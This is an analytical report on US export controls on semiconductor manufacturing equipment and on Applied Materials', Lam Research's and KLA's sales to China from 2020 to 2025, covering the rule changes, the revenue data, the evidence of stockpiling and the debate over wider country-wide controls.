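# US chip-tool makers' sales to China under export controls: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA

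## How the controls worked up to 2023, and which sales they left legal

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are the three largest American makers of the machines used to produce computer chips. The industry calls these machines tools and the factories that use them fabs; in official texts, the tools are called "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", or SME. In October 2022 the United States sharply tightened its limits on selling these tools to China, to keep Chinese fabs from making the advanced chips used in artificial intelligence and modern weapons. The three firms' sales to China then rose, and in their 2024 financial years customers there supplied about 40% of their revenue. This was largely because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, wrote the rules to cover only part of what the firms sell.

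### The firms and their tools

A fab builds circuits on a silicon disc, called a wafer, by repeating a few operations many times. Deposition tools lay down thin films, lithography tools print a pattern, etching tools cut it into the material, and inspection tools check for defects. Lam concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning. KLA makes inspection and measuring tools. Applied Materials has the widest range and sells in most categories except lithography, where the Dutch company ASML holds about 83% of the market. The American firms' closest foreign rival is Tokyo Electron of Japan, which competes with Lam and Applied in etching and deposition and with KLA in some product lines. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, collected sales data from all five companies and puts their combined share of the world market at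 80 to 85%.

Fabs continue to rely on toolmakers long after delivery for servicing, which covers installation, repair, calibration, spare parts and software support. The toolmakers' service divisions also train customers to get more out of the machines. Before October 2022, such help could extend to planning an advanced Chinese fab and solving its production problems, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the help sometimes included contract research on advanced manufacturing processes. Control over servicing therefore gives a government some leverage over tools already in China, which the later rules used.

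### The controls from 2020 to 2023

Chip generations are called "nodes" and labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser, more advanced chips. On 18 December 2020 BIS added Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, and ten related companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US officials consider a security concern. Under this entity-based control, anyone sending a listed company an item subject to US export rules needs a licence, however ordinary the item.

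The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) paired this broad requirement with a lenient review policy. Officials would apply a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and would judge everything else case by case. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's note *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* pointed out that the rule did not specify which items those were. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the rule named, plainly qualifies, but that is ASML's product and the Dutch government was already keeping it out of China. Fabs can use many etching, deposition and inspection tools for older chips as well as advanced ones, so "uniquely required", read literally, covers very little of what the three American firms make.

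The listing still changed how the companies did business. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). From 2020 on, Applied had to file hundreds of licence applications.

The much larger step came with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rules of 7 October 2022. They set up a country-wide control, a list of specified tools that need a licence for any buyer in China. They also created an end-use control, which covers every item subject to US rules if the exporter knows that it will go to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. A fab falls under this control if it makes any of the following:

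- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less

Exporters also need a licence for chipmaking items when they do not know what the fab makes, and for items that would help Chinese firms build their own tools.

Under the last main element, the US-persons clause, a "US person" (an individual or a firm) needs a licence to ship foreign-made items to an advanced Chinese fab, help others ship them, or service them there. BIS based the clause on its existing power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. Under the October rules, officials would presume denial of most applications, but would consider applications for fabs in China owned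 by US or allied-country companies case by case.

BIS expected few license applications from the tool rules. It forecast 50 more a year from the tool list, 25 from the end-use control on chipmaking and five from the US-persons clause, compared with 1,600 from the parallel controls on chips and computers. BIS may have thought that the tool rules were narrow, or that few exporters would apply when refusal was likely.

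The US controls did not apply to most of ASML's or Tokyo Electron's business. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls in March 2023. Japan's covered 23 types of tool and took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* calls them a real breakthrough in coordination but weaker than the American rules. It cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, on the differences: the allies did not restrict what their citizens could do for advanced Chinese fabs, had nothing like the Entity List, and had no specific controls on supplies to China's own toolmakers. A Japanese engineer from Tokyo Electron could therefore keep servicing tools in a fab that was off limits to Lam.

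In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its rules again. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of tool to the country-wide list, extended the licence requirement to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, and formally defined "advanced-node" chips. BIS also loosened the US-persons clause somewhat, making it easier for Americans to keep working for companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally.

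### A short list for all of China, a long one for certain fabs

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the country-wide list held just over three dozen kinds of tool by 2025, all of them needed only for advanced production. The list left out node-agnostic tools, which can make both advanced and older chips, and exporters needed a licence for those only for certain buyers or uses. BIS called this "a scalpel approach", and its exchanges with industry show how it kept the list short. The 2022 version covered equipment capable of filling tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten. One commenter objected that fabs had used tungsten deposition tools of this kind at 90 nanometres and above for more than two decades. In 2023 BIS rewrote the entry to describe equipment designed for more specific processes.

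Suppose Lam builds an etching tool in the United States that is not on the country-wide list. If a listed company orders it for a fab that makes 7-nanometre logic chips, Lam needs a licence both because the buyer is listed and because of what the fab makes, and officials will presume denial. If an unlisted company orders the same tool for a 28-nanometre fab, which is above the threshold, Lam can ship it without a licence, install it, train the staff and supply spare parts for years. Lam must still know its customer, and BIS recommends that it get a written statement of end use and check other available information. If Lam cannot tell what the fab produces, it needs a licence.

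Sales to SMIC's own 28-nanometre lines need a licence because SMIC is on the Entity List, but under the 2020 policy, officials review applications for those sales case by case.

The weak point of the controls is that a tool sold to a 28-nanometre fab can also be used to make more advanced chips. One commenter warned BIS that Chinese foundries sometimes resell whole production lines. BIS replied in 2023 that moving a tool within China could already require authorisation, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site. On-site staff are a reasonable check while the supplier's engineers keep visiting, but this relies heavily on the supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes two ways around the rules. Some of the companies that BIS listed in September 2025 were accused of passing controlled tools to SMIC. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker,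 which was not on the Entity List, reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell below the 2022 threshold.

### What BIS approved for SMIC

Licence data give some idea of how case-by-case review worked in practice. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker, which the House Select Committee on the CCP does not name, filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its listed affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without action, and another 32 were still pending. A second toolmaker filed 66 applications up to September 2024, of which BIS approved 39 and denied five. Of the applications it either approved or denied, BIS approved 83% for the first toolmaker and 89% for the second.

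Those approval rates show that being on the Entity List did not, by itself, cut SMIC off from foreign tools, but they do not show that it got advanced ones. The committee had no list of the items and thought the approvals were very likely for older-generation equipment. The totals also do not separate applications from before October 2022 from those made later, when a presumption of denial covered SMIC's advanced fabs. Applications differ in size too, since a single one can name several affiliates.

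### Tools made outside the United States

Only items subject to US export rules can require a US licence. These include anything located in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made item is also covered if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25%, or if it falls under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or containing parts made that way. Up to 2023, BIS had applied that rule mainly to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, and to AI and supercomputer chips. It did not extend the rule to chip tools more broadly until December 2024.

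A tool that an American firm built in Asia with few controlled American parts could therefore fall outside the Entity List requirement. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that a new Commerce rule would affect the tools KLA made in California; the company also had plants in Israel and Singapore. Applied and KLA have since committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest manufacturing site in Malaysia. In October 2022 the US-persons clause narrowed this gap by barring American companies from sending even foreign-made tools to advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Tools built abroad with few controlled American parts could still go to SMIC's older lines.

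Finishing a US-made machine abroad did not make it a foreign product under the export rules. Applied built ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into the wafer to change its electrical properties, in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In 2020 it began preparing a second route for SMIC's orders. It started building the machines in Gloucester, sent them with nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea for final assembly and testing, and then shipped them to China. Its trade staff believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that this test comes from customs law and does not apply under the export rules. The machines were still American, so the 25% threshold did not apply. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum,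 according to the Bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). In the penalty order, the Bureau also accepted that the implanters' enclosures and wafer-handling fronts, which Applied made in Asia and shipped from Singapore, were outside US rules.

CSIS tried to measure how much of the trade had moved. It took the three firms' revenue from China and subtracted the share from services and from other products, such as display equipment. It divided the result by the value of all companies' exports of chipmaking machinery from the United States to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, so these exports equalled about nine-tenths of the three firms' China tool sales in 2016 and about a third in 2024.

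Several things besides new factories could change that number. Company accounts and trade statistics cover different twelve-month periods, and a firm may book revenue well after a tool leaves port. A company that exports to its own subsidiary may declare a lower price than the Chinese customer pays. Services may make up a different share of revenue in China than elsewhere, and the 2024 figure in CSIS's revenue series is an estimate. Routing could matter most, because a tool built in Massachusetts and sent through South Korea would probably be recorded as an export to South Korea. The ratio therefore tracks where tools ship from better than where firms make them. Still, the plants in Singapore and Malaysia suggest that much of the change is real.

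The firms' reasons for moving are less clear. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to exports from US soil. But an unlisted 28-nanometre fab could have bought most of the same tools from California without a licence, so avoiding the controls then in force cannot explain the whole shift. The same sources said Chinese customers also added pressure, and by 2024 were requiring suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

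## 2023 and 2024: record China shares and the evidence of stockpiling

The three firms' sales to China dipped after the October 2022 rules, then rose steeply from the second half of 2023. The pattern is clearest at Applied, whose China revenue was $1.15 billion in the quarter to January 2023, averaged about $1.57 billion over the next two quarters, and reached $2.96 billion in the quarter to October 2023. The rules still allowed unlisted Chinese fabs to buy most tools for older chips, and those fabs were buying heavily.

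### Revenue and share by fiscal year

Applied's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of October, Lam's on the last Sunday of June and KLA's on 30 June. This affects comparisons of the surge that began in mid-2023, because sales from August to October 2023 count towards fiscal 2023 at Applied but fiscal 2024 at Lam and KLA.

| Firm | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Highest quarterly share |
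|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.25bn (28%) | $7.25bn (27%) | $10.12bn (37%) | 45%, quarter to January 2024 |
| Lam Research | about $5.3bn (31%) | about $4.5bn (26%) | about $6.3bn (42%) | 48%, quarter to September 2023 |
| KLA | $2.66bn (29%) | $2.87bn (27%) | $4.20bn (43%) | 43% or more |

The three firms' combined revenue from China was about $15.3 billion in fiscal 2022 (29% of their total revenue), $14.6 billion in fiscal 2023 (27%) and $20.6 billion in fiscal 2024 (40%). Lam's dollar amounts are its reported China percentages multiplied by its total revenue. China averaged 43% of KLA's revenue over fiscal 2024, so its share in KLA's highest quarter was at least that high.

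CSIS writes that the three firms' China revenue grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. The annual figures contradict this for fiscal 2023, when China revenue fell by about 4% and revenue elsewhere rose by about 8%. CSIS may mean cumulative growth since 2016, which would be consistent with the figures. The 2023 dip and the 40% jump that followed need more explanation than steady growth would.

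Sales to China also include sales to foreign companies with fabs there. Applied Materials and KLA both assign revenue by shipping destination, so their China totals include sales to South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers' fabs in the country. Those fabs probably account for a minority of the sales. Across the five largest toolmakers, state-owned Chinese enterprises accounted for 69% of China revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which leaves at most 31% for foreign owners and private Chinese firms combined.

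Bank of America analysts found that China's share of revenue at Applied, Lam, KLA and ASML rose from 17% in the fourth quarter of 2022 to 41% in the first quarter of 2024 (NBC DFW, 2024). They said the share rose because China had sped up its purchases after the October 2022 restrictions in order to develop its own chipmaking.

The rise in China's share of Applied's revenue looks larger than it was when measured from January 2023. By January 2024, the share had risen by 28 percentage points from that low starting point, but by only 11 from late 2021. China had supplied 34% of revenue in the quarter to October 2021, and Applied Materials (2022) reported only 20% for the same quarter a year later. The new rules cost the company about $280 million in that later quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *Applied Materials Delivers Strong FY 2022 Numbers Despite Headwinds*. Even if all of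 that was lost China business, adding it back brings the share only to 23%, so most of the drop had other causes.

### How a flat quarter produced a record share

A China share also rises when customers elsewhere buy less. In the quarter to January 2024, Applied's total revenue was almost exactly what it had been a year earlier, as figures from Applied Materials (2024) show:

| | Quarter to January 2023 | Quarter to January 2024 | Change |
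|---|---|---|---|
| China | $1,145m | $2,997m | +$1,852m |
| Everywhere else | $5,594m | $3,710m | −$1,884m |
| Total | $6,739m | $6,707m | −$32m |
| China share | 17% | 45% | +28 points |

Suppose that sales elsewhere had held at $5,594 million. Total revenue would then have been $8,591 million, and China's $2,997 million would have made up 35% of it. On this reckoning, growth in China accounts for about 18 of the 28 points, and the slump elsewhere for the other 10. (The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. With China flat and only the slump, the share would have reached 24%, a rise of 7 points.)

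Taiwan accounts for three-quarters of the slump. Applied's sales there fell 72%, from $1,968 million to $559 million, while its logic-chip customers were spending less on their most advanced production lines. The drop had little to do with Chinese demand, though it may have freed factory capacity for Chinese orders.

The same thing happened at the other two firms. KLA's total revenue fell 7% in fiscal 2024 and its sales to South Korea halved, while its sales to China rose 46%. Lam's total revenue fell 14.5%, mainly because makers of storage memory cut their spending. If the three firms' combined sales outside China had held at their fiscal 2023 level, China's share in fiscal 2024 would have been about 34% instead of 40%.

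The share is the right number for how much a firm depends on China. For how much equipment China obtained, dollars are better. The industry association SEMI put Chinese spending on chip tools at $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, a rise of 35%. In mid-2024 SEMI had forecast just over $35 billion for that year, so the final figure was about 40% above the forecast. (The House committee's total of $38 billion for five toolmakers in 2024 uses company fiscal years and includes services.)

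### What Chinese customers bought

Much of the money went on tools for older chips. Applied reported that in fiscal 2024 its logic-chip customers spent less on leading-edge production and more on less advanced production. Lam's growth in the quarter to June 2024 came from memory and from heavy Chinese spending on "specialty and mature nodes", according to Counterpoint Research's *Lam Research June Quarter Revenue Rises 21% YoY on Strong DRAM Demand* (2024).

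Fabs that make older types of chips may use modern machines. Many older lines process wafers 200 millimetres across, while a modern 28-nanometre fab uses 300-millimetre wafers. Applied's sales of 200-millimetre equipment to China fell in fiscal 2024, even as its China revenue rose by 40%. Chinese buyers were mostly equipping modern fabs, and many of the tools in such fabs can also make more advanced chips.

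Memory was the other large item. DRAM makers accounted for 13% of Applied's chip-tool revenue in the quarter to January 2023 and 34% a year later, an increase of about $1 billion. Applied did not report how much of that came from China. But when China's share fell to 30% in late 2024, the company linked the fall to the end of unusually large DRAM shipments, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Q4 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2024). The most likely buyer is CXMT, although the South Korean company SK Hynix also makes DRAM in China. If CXMT was the buyer, part of the surge went to a company working very close to the advanced-node threshold.

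Chinese customers also bought more spare parts and services. Applied named both as reasons for its higher China revenue in fiscal 2024, but they were probably a small part of the increase. Revenue from the division that sells them grew by $493 million worldwide that year, while Applied's total revenue from China grew by $2.87 billion. Parts sales weakened elsewhere, notably in Taiwan, so the division's growth in China could have been somewhat more than $493 million, but new machines must still account for most of the increase in China revenue.

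### What "stockpiling" could mean

CSIS thinks Chinese chipmakers most likely bought tools in 2023 and 2024 that they would otherwise have bought later. They had good reason to, because the US government had said since 2022 that it would update the controls every year, so tools that were still legal to buy might soon be restricted. CSIS compares this to Huawei, which stockpiled several years' supply of American chips before the United States closed the gaps in earlier controls.

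"Stockpiling" here can mean storing machines, building fabs before there are customers for the chips, or hoarding spare parts. The differences matter for designing controls because a machine in storage makes no chips until someone installs it, so a ban on servicing could still keep it idle. A fab that is already running needs only upkeep, and a large store of parts would weaken a servicing ban for as long as the parts lasted.

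The evidence that Chinese chipmakers stockpiled tools consists mainly of remarks by executives. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had. In August, a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. CSIS, which reports all three remarks, says the first two effectively confirm that many tools had not yet been installed.

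That reading is plausible, but the executives' words don't establish it. A fab can take months to install a machine, test it and bring it up to full production, and "digesting" could also describe a company with a hundred new machines at that stage. The executives also had an interest in how they described the situation, since they were preparing investors for lower sales.

Revenue figures cannot show whether Chinese customers stockpiled machines, because toolmakers generally book a sale when a machine ships or arrives, even if the customer then stores it. Applied's warranty reserve provides weak evidence of stockpiling. The company sets money aside when it books a sale, but the warranty normally runs for 12 months from installation, so uninstalled machines would make the reserve grow. The reserve rose from $302 million in January 2023 to $344 million in January 2024, while revenue was flat.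 However, it covers customers worldwide, and it would also have grown if Applied expected repairs to cost more.

According to CSIS, the executives' remarks about digestion covered spare parts as well as machines, and Applied's report of higher Chinese spending on parts fits with that. Parts are the easiest thing to hoard because they are small and a fab will eventually use most of them, but a fab with more machines needs more parts anyway. On its call for the June 2024 quarter, as transcribed in AllMind's *Q4 2024 Lam Research Corp Earnings Call* (2024), Lam's management described growth that came largely from spares and from Reliant, its line of older-generation equipment. That remark was not about China in particular, so it does not help much in judging whether Chinese fabs stockpiled parts.

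ASML's sales are the most striking evidence that China was building whole production lines ahead of demand. Immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by shining light through a layer of water, are the best lithography tools China can buy. China took 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in fiscal 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Most of ASML's simpler dry machines also went to China in both 2023 and 2024, as the House Select Committee on the CCP found.

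Chinese companies were buying lithography, etching, deposition and inspection tools, all of which a fab needs in rough proportion. That looks more like equipping fabs than hoarding one scarce item. But immersion lithography machines were also an obvious target for the next round of controls, and a buyer who feared losing access would have ordered them first. These percentages are also shares, so they rise when other customers buy less.

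### Purchases brought forward or real expansion?

The rival explanation is that China was expanding its production of older chips and would have done so under any export rules. The House committee's own evidence supports this. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since the controls began, while its world market share in older chips kept rising. CSIS also thinks China would probably have expanded massively whatever Washington did. It adds that many foreign companies were wary of investing in older chips because they feared a Chinese glut, which left toolmakers few other buyers for the equipment.

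The timing suggests that customers brought purchases forward. Applied's China revenue in the quarter from August to October 2023 was nearly double the average of the previous two quarters. Japan's controls had just taken effect, the Dutch ones were starting and the United States was revising its own. But the quarter also fell in the period of large DRAM shipments, and one or two big memory projects could explain much of the jump. Some of the machines Applied delivered to China in 2023 may also have been ordered before the October 2022 rules, as it had $19 billion of unfilled orders that month, 62% more than a year earlier.

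Both explanations can be true of the same machine. A company that planned to open a 28-nanometre fab in 2026 might have bought the tools in 2023 for fear of losing the chance. The difference should show in later spending. If Chinese companies had mostly brought purchases forward, their spending should have dropped below its old level while they used up what they had. If they were expanding, it should have held up for as long as they kept building.

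No such drop had occurred by the end of 2024. Applied Materials (2024) reported China revenue of $2.14 billion for the quarter to October 2024, which was 29% below the January peak but still above the fiscal 2023 average of $1.81 billion a quarter. Lam Research (2024) reported that China's share of its revenue was still 39% in the quarter to June 2024. SEMI's final figure for 2024 far exceeded a forecast made in the same month that the ASML and ASM executives predicted a slowdown. These figures are some evidence against the idea that Chinese fabs had already bought more than they could use. They do not rule out stockpiling, because the threat of new controls still gave Chinese buyers a reason to stockpile. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Biden administration was considering broader restrictions.

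The three firms' China revenue was $5.9 billion higher in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2023. If the entire increase came from purchases made early, it would equal about five months of sales at the 2023 rate. The amount bought early could be larger, since some of the 2023 purchases may also have been early, or much smaller if most of the new fabs were going ahead anyway.

A count of idle machines would help show whether Chinese buyers were stockpiling, but neither CSIS nor the three firms' accounts provide one. The House committee writes of "vast stockpiles" of tools without separating those in storage from those in use. The toolmakers probably know roughly how many machines are idle, since their engineers install most of them.

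## Late 2024 and 2025: the case for wider controls and the firms' reply

On 2 December 2024, BIS issued its third major set of rules on chip tools. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes new controls on 24 types of tool and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. Most of the additions were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, which now needed a licence to buy American parts.

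### The December 2024 rules

The biggest change concerned tools made abroad, such as those Lam builds in Malaysia, which until then could fall outside US export rules. The new rules cover any tool of a listed type that contains a chip made with US technology. Practically every tool contains chips, and chipmakers everywhere use American machines, so this test could in principle cover every toolmaker in the world. The test applies to sales of tools on the country-wide list to any buyer in China, while for a longer list that includes many node-agnostic tools, it applies only to sales involving certain companies on the Entity List. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts 16 such companies.

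BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Tokyo Electron can therefore ship a tool from Japan to one of those 16 companies without a US licence, but needs one to ship the same tool from South Korea. The Japanese and Dutch governments had matched the American country-wide list but had still not adopted the broader ban on supplying particular fabs, so the exemption left Tokyo Electron, Lam's closest rival, free to sell where Lam could not.

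In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, thought that the product rule would settle the argument over American tools built in Asia, but he criticised much of the rest of the package. Chinese buyers had had months of warning, which they used to stockpile. BIS had left CXMT off the Entity List, although it had reportedly almost tripled its memory output in two years. BIS did list XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC, but let it keep buying many less advanced tools. Industry sources had told Allen that YMTC evaded its own listing through shell companies and partners, of which XMC was arguably the most important. They also said that private BIS letters about individual fabs or buyers had greatly expanded what toolmakers could legally sell.

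In his closing pages, Allen recommends controls that are speedy, simple and frequently updated, which he thinks would work far better than an elaborate policy that comes too late. He does not call for a China-wide ban in those pages.

### The House committee's figures

Lawmakers called for wider controls in October 2025, when the House Select Committee on the CCP published the results of an 11-month investigation. The committee had asked the five largest toolmakers for sales data covering fiscal 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It accepted the data as accurate and let each firm comment on the findings. In fiscal 2024 the five firms had $38 billion in revenue from China, 39% of their total and 66% more than in fiscal 2022. The committee did not look for illegal sales and alleged none.

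The committee calls a company "restricted" if it is on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, or a Defense Department list of companies with Chinese military ties. The last two lists do not in themselves require an export licence. In fiscal 2024, the three American firms sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time, 56% less than in fiscal 2022. These sales made up 1.5% of the firms' worldwide revenue.

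So American firms do largely stop selling to a company once it is restricted. The difficulty is that Washington often acts late, as Lam's China revenue illustrates:

| Lam's Chinese customers | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
| Restricted afterwards, by February 2025 | 10% | 52% |
| Still unrestricted in February 2025 | 61% | 41% |

The committee gives the first row, which fell by 22 points, and the sum of the first two, which rose by 20 points, from 39% to 59%. It notes that these changes are nearly the same size and suggests that Lam may have moved sales from restricted customers to substitutes for them. But the near match is misleading, because the sum includes the customers that were already restricted. The share of the companies restricted later alone rose by 42 points, and Lam's sales to them went from about $0.4 billion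 to $3.3 billion.

These numbers do not show that Lam steered the business, because they would look the same if Lam had obeyed the rules, lost some customers and then filled large orders from others. CXMT may account for part of the rise, since the committee counts it as restricted and it was expanding quickly. CXMT makes DRAM, so it is not much of a substitute for SMIC, which makes logic chips, or for YMTC, which makes storage memory. Still, more than half of Lam's China revenue in the year to June 2024 came from companies that the US government had restricted by February 2025.

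### Controls on all of China

The committee's main proposal is to replace much of this company-by-company system with country-wide controls and a presumption of denial. Sellers would no longer have to work out who was really buying, and buyers would not be able to avoid the controls by using a new company name.

The Shenzhen city government's fabs are the committee's best example. BIS listed one of them, PXW, in December 2022. The same state-owned group also owned SwaySure and PST, which BIS did not list until December 2024. In the meantime, both were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. Shortly before the committee reported, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a listed one. That rule would not cover a listed company's sister companies unless BIS also listed their owner.

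The other problem is diversion inside China. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Allen quotes, allege that SMIC ordered tools for 28-nanometre production and used them to make 7-nanometre chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar point to a House subcommittee in November 2025. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) listed new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that were publicly described as 28-nanometre projects but, he said, appeared to be working well below 28 nanometres. A country-wide control would depend much less on what customers said they were making.

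In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS acknowledged a drawback of its narrower approach, writing that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

The best objection is that a country-wide control would also stop sales to many fabs that nobody suspects of anything. As of February 2025, Washington had still not restricted the customers behind 41% of Lam's fiscal 2024 China revenue. If the aim is to keep China from making AI chips, that is a lot of business to give up for a simpler rule. The committee and McGuire accept the loss partly because they also want to slow China's growth in older chips, which they fear the rest of the world will come to depend on. A reader who does not share that second aim should find the case for a country-wide control much weaker, and might prefer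 a longer Entity List that BIS updates faster, which the committee and McGuire also want.

### More tools, and the parts inside them

A country-wide ban on the few tools now listed would change little, because China already cannot buy them. The proposal therefore depends on adding tools to the list, and the committee suggests two ways to do that.

One proposal is to control every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. All advanced fabs use wafers of that size, so the rule would cover every tool on an advanced production line. It would also be very hard to design around. The present list defines tools by technical performance, and a manufacturer can sometimes build a model that falls just short of the limit. The drawback is that the rule would also cover tools used for older chips, since fabs use 300-millimetre wafers for chips as far back as the 90-nanometre generation.

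The other is to extend BIS's existing controls on node-agnostic tools from certain fabs to the whole country. These include etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools, as well as ASML's older immersion lithography machines. Lithography orders illustrate the committee's concern. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion models in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero. Orders for the next model down, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled in 2024. Chinese buyers said they wanted it for older chips, but it can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently.

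The committee also wants controls on components. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their parts from other companies, and China's toolmakers need the same vacuum pumps, power supplies and optics. The December 2024 listings cut most Chinese toolmakers off from American parts. According to McGuire, the listings had less effect than they might have, because Japan is the other large supplier and many tools can use parts from competing vendors.

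That is also the main objection to wider coverage. When several countries make a tool or a part, an American ban means the American firm loses a sale and the Chinese buyer goes elsewhere. The committee partly concedes this and would allow licences for 300-millimetre tools where a Chinese company already makes a comparable one in quantity. For everything else, it argues that a short list helps Chinese toolmakers, because they can replace a few foreign machines at a time while their customers keep running on imported ones. A long list would force them to replace everything at once. The argument is good if Japan and the Netherlands join in. Without them, Chinese fabs could keep buying much of what they need from Tokyo Electron and would not face that pressure.

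### Limits on servicing

The committee writes that advanced chip production in China would "grind to a halt" without the five firms' annual sales. Machines already installed would keep working for some time, however, and a government has to restrict servicing to affect them.

According to McGuire, American engineers left advanced Chinese fabs after October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese engineers still work on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. He and the committee propose a legal way to restrict this work without the Dutch and Japanese governments' consent. US rules forbid anyone to knowingly service an illegally exported item. BIS would issue guidance stating that advanced Chinese fabs have probably obtained some of their equipment illegally, or are probably making chips in breach of the rules. Anyone servicing a machine there would then need a US licence. The committee would allow some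 exceptions, such as work needed to keep a lithography machine secure.

McGuire expects the effect to be large. He thinks that China probably could not keep its immersion lithography machines running without ASML, and that 7-nanometre production would decline. SMIC has continued to make 7-nanometre chips without American engineers since 2022, but that does not show whether he is right. Either the Dutch and Japanese kept its lines going, or it needs less outside help than McGuire believes.

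The proposal would also leave Washington with less information about Chinese fabs. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, whose paper for CSIS is discussed below, argue that Washington has long learned what those fabs can do from American firms' work in China. BIS has cited toolmakers' on-site staff as a safeguard against diversion. American staff have already left the advanced fabs, so the proposal would now remove the only allied engineers still there. That is a real loss, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh the help those engineers give the fabs.

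### What the firms say they lose

The toolmakers reply that foreign rivals take the business they give up, that lower revenue means less research, and that each new rule pushes China to replace American tools. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, makes this case most fully. CSIS published it in November 2024 with funding from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, another American toolmaker.

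Several American toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they had rapidly lost market share in Chinese fabs to foreign suppliers. Some rivals advertised that their products contained no American parts and so were not subject to American rules. Chinese customers also avoided American tools that were still legal, because they feared that later rules would cut off the supplier. These losses are compatible with record sales, since a firm can sell more in a booming market while its share shrinks.

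The public evidence is thin, as Reinsch and colleagues admit. They suggest that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers on how many Chinese tenders they win and lose. Their best evidence is an April 2024 study by the New York Federal Reserve, which found that affected American suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% after export controls, while non-American suppliers to the same Chinese companies earned more. That study was not limited to toolmakers.

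According to the House committee's data, Tokyo Electron alone sold $1.23 billion in 2024 to companies restricted at the time, compared with $786 million for the three American firms combined. ASML sold $2.98 billion, but that figure does little to support the firms' case. ASML sells mainly lithography machines, which none of the American firms makes, so it can hardly have taken much of this business from them.

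Tokyo Electron does compete with all three. If every dollar it earned from restricted companies in 2024 would otherwise have gone to Applied, Lam or KLA, the three lost $1.23 billion in sales, or about 2.4% of their combined revenue. The true figure is probably lower, because Tokyo Electron also makes machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material, which Applied does not. But this estimate leaves out sales lost to smaller foreign firms and to Chinese ones, and sales lost because unrestricted customers now avoid American suppliers, which the committee's data don't cover.

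The increase is also less dramatic than it sounds. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to restricted companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. According to the committee's report, these companies' share of the two firms' China revenue grew by 50%, so total China revenue must have roughly doubled or more. McGuire told Congress that the total itself had grown by only 50%. Some of the increase also occurred because the lists grew. Sales to YMTC, for instance, count as restricted only from December 2022, when BIS listed it.

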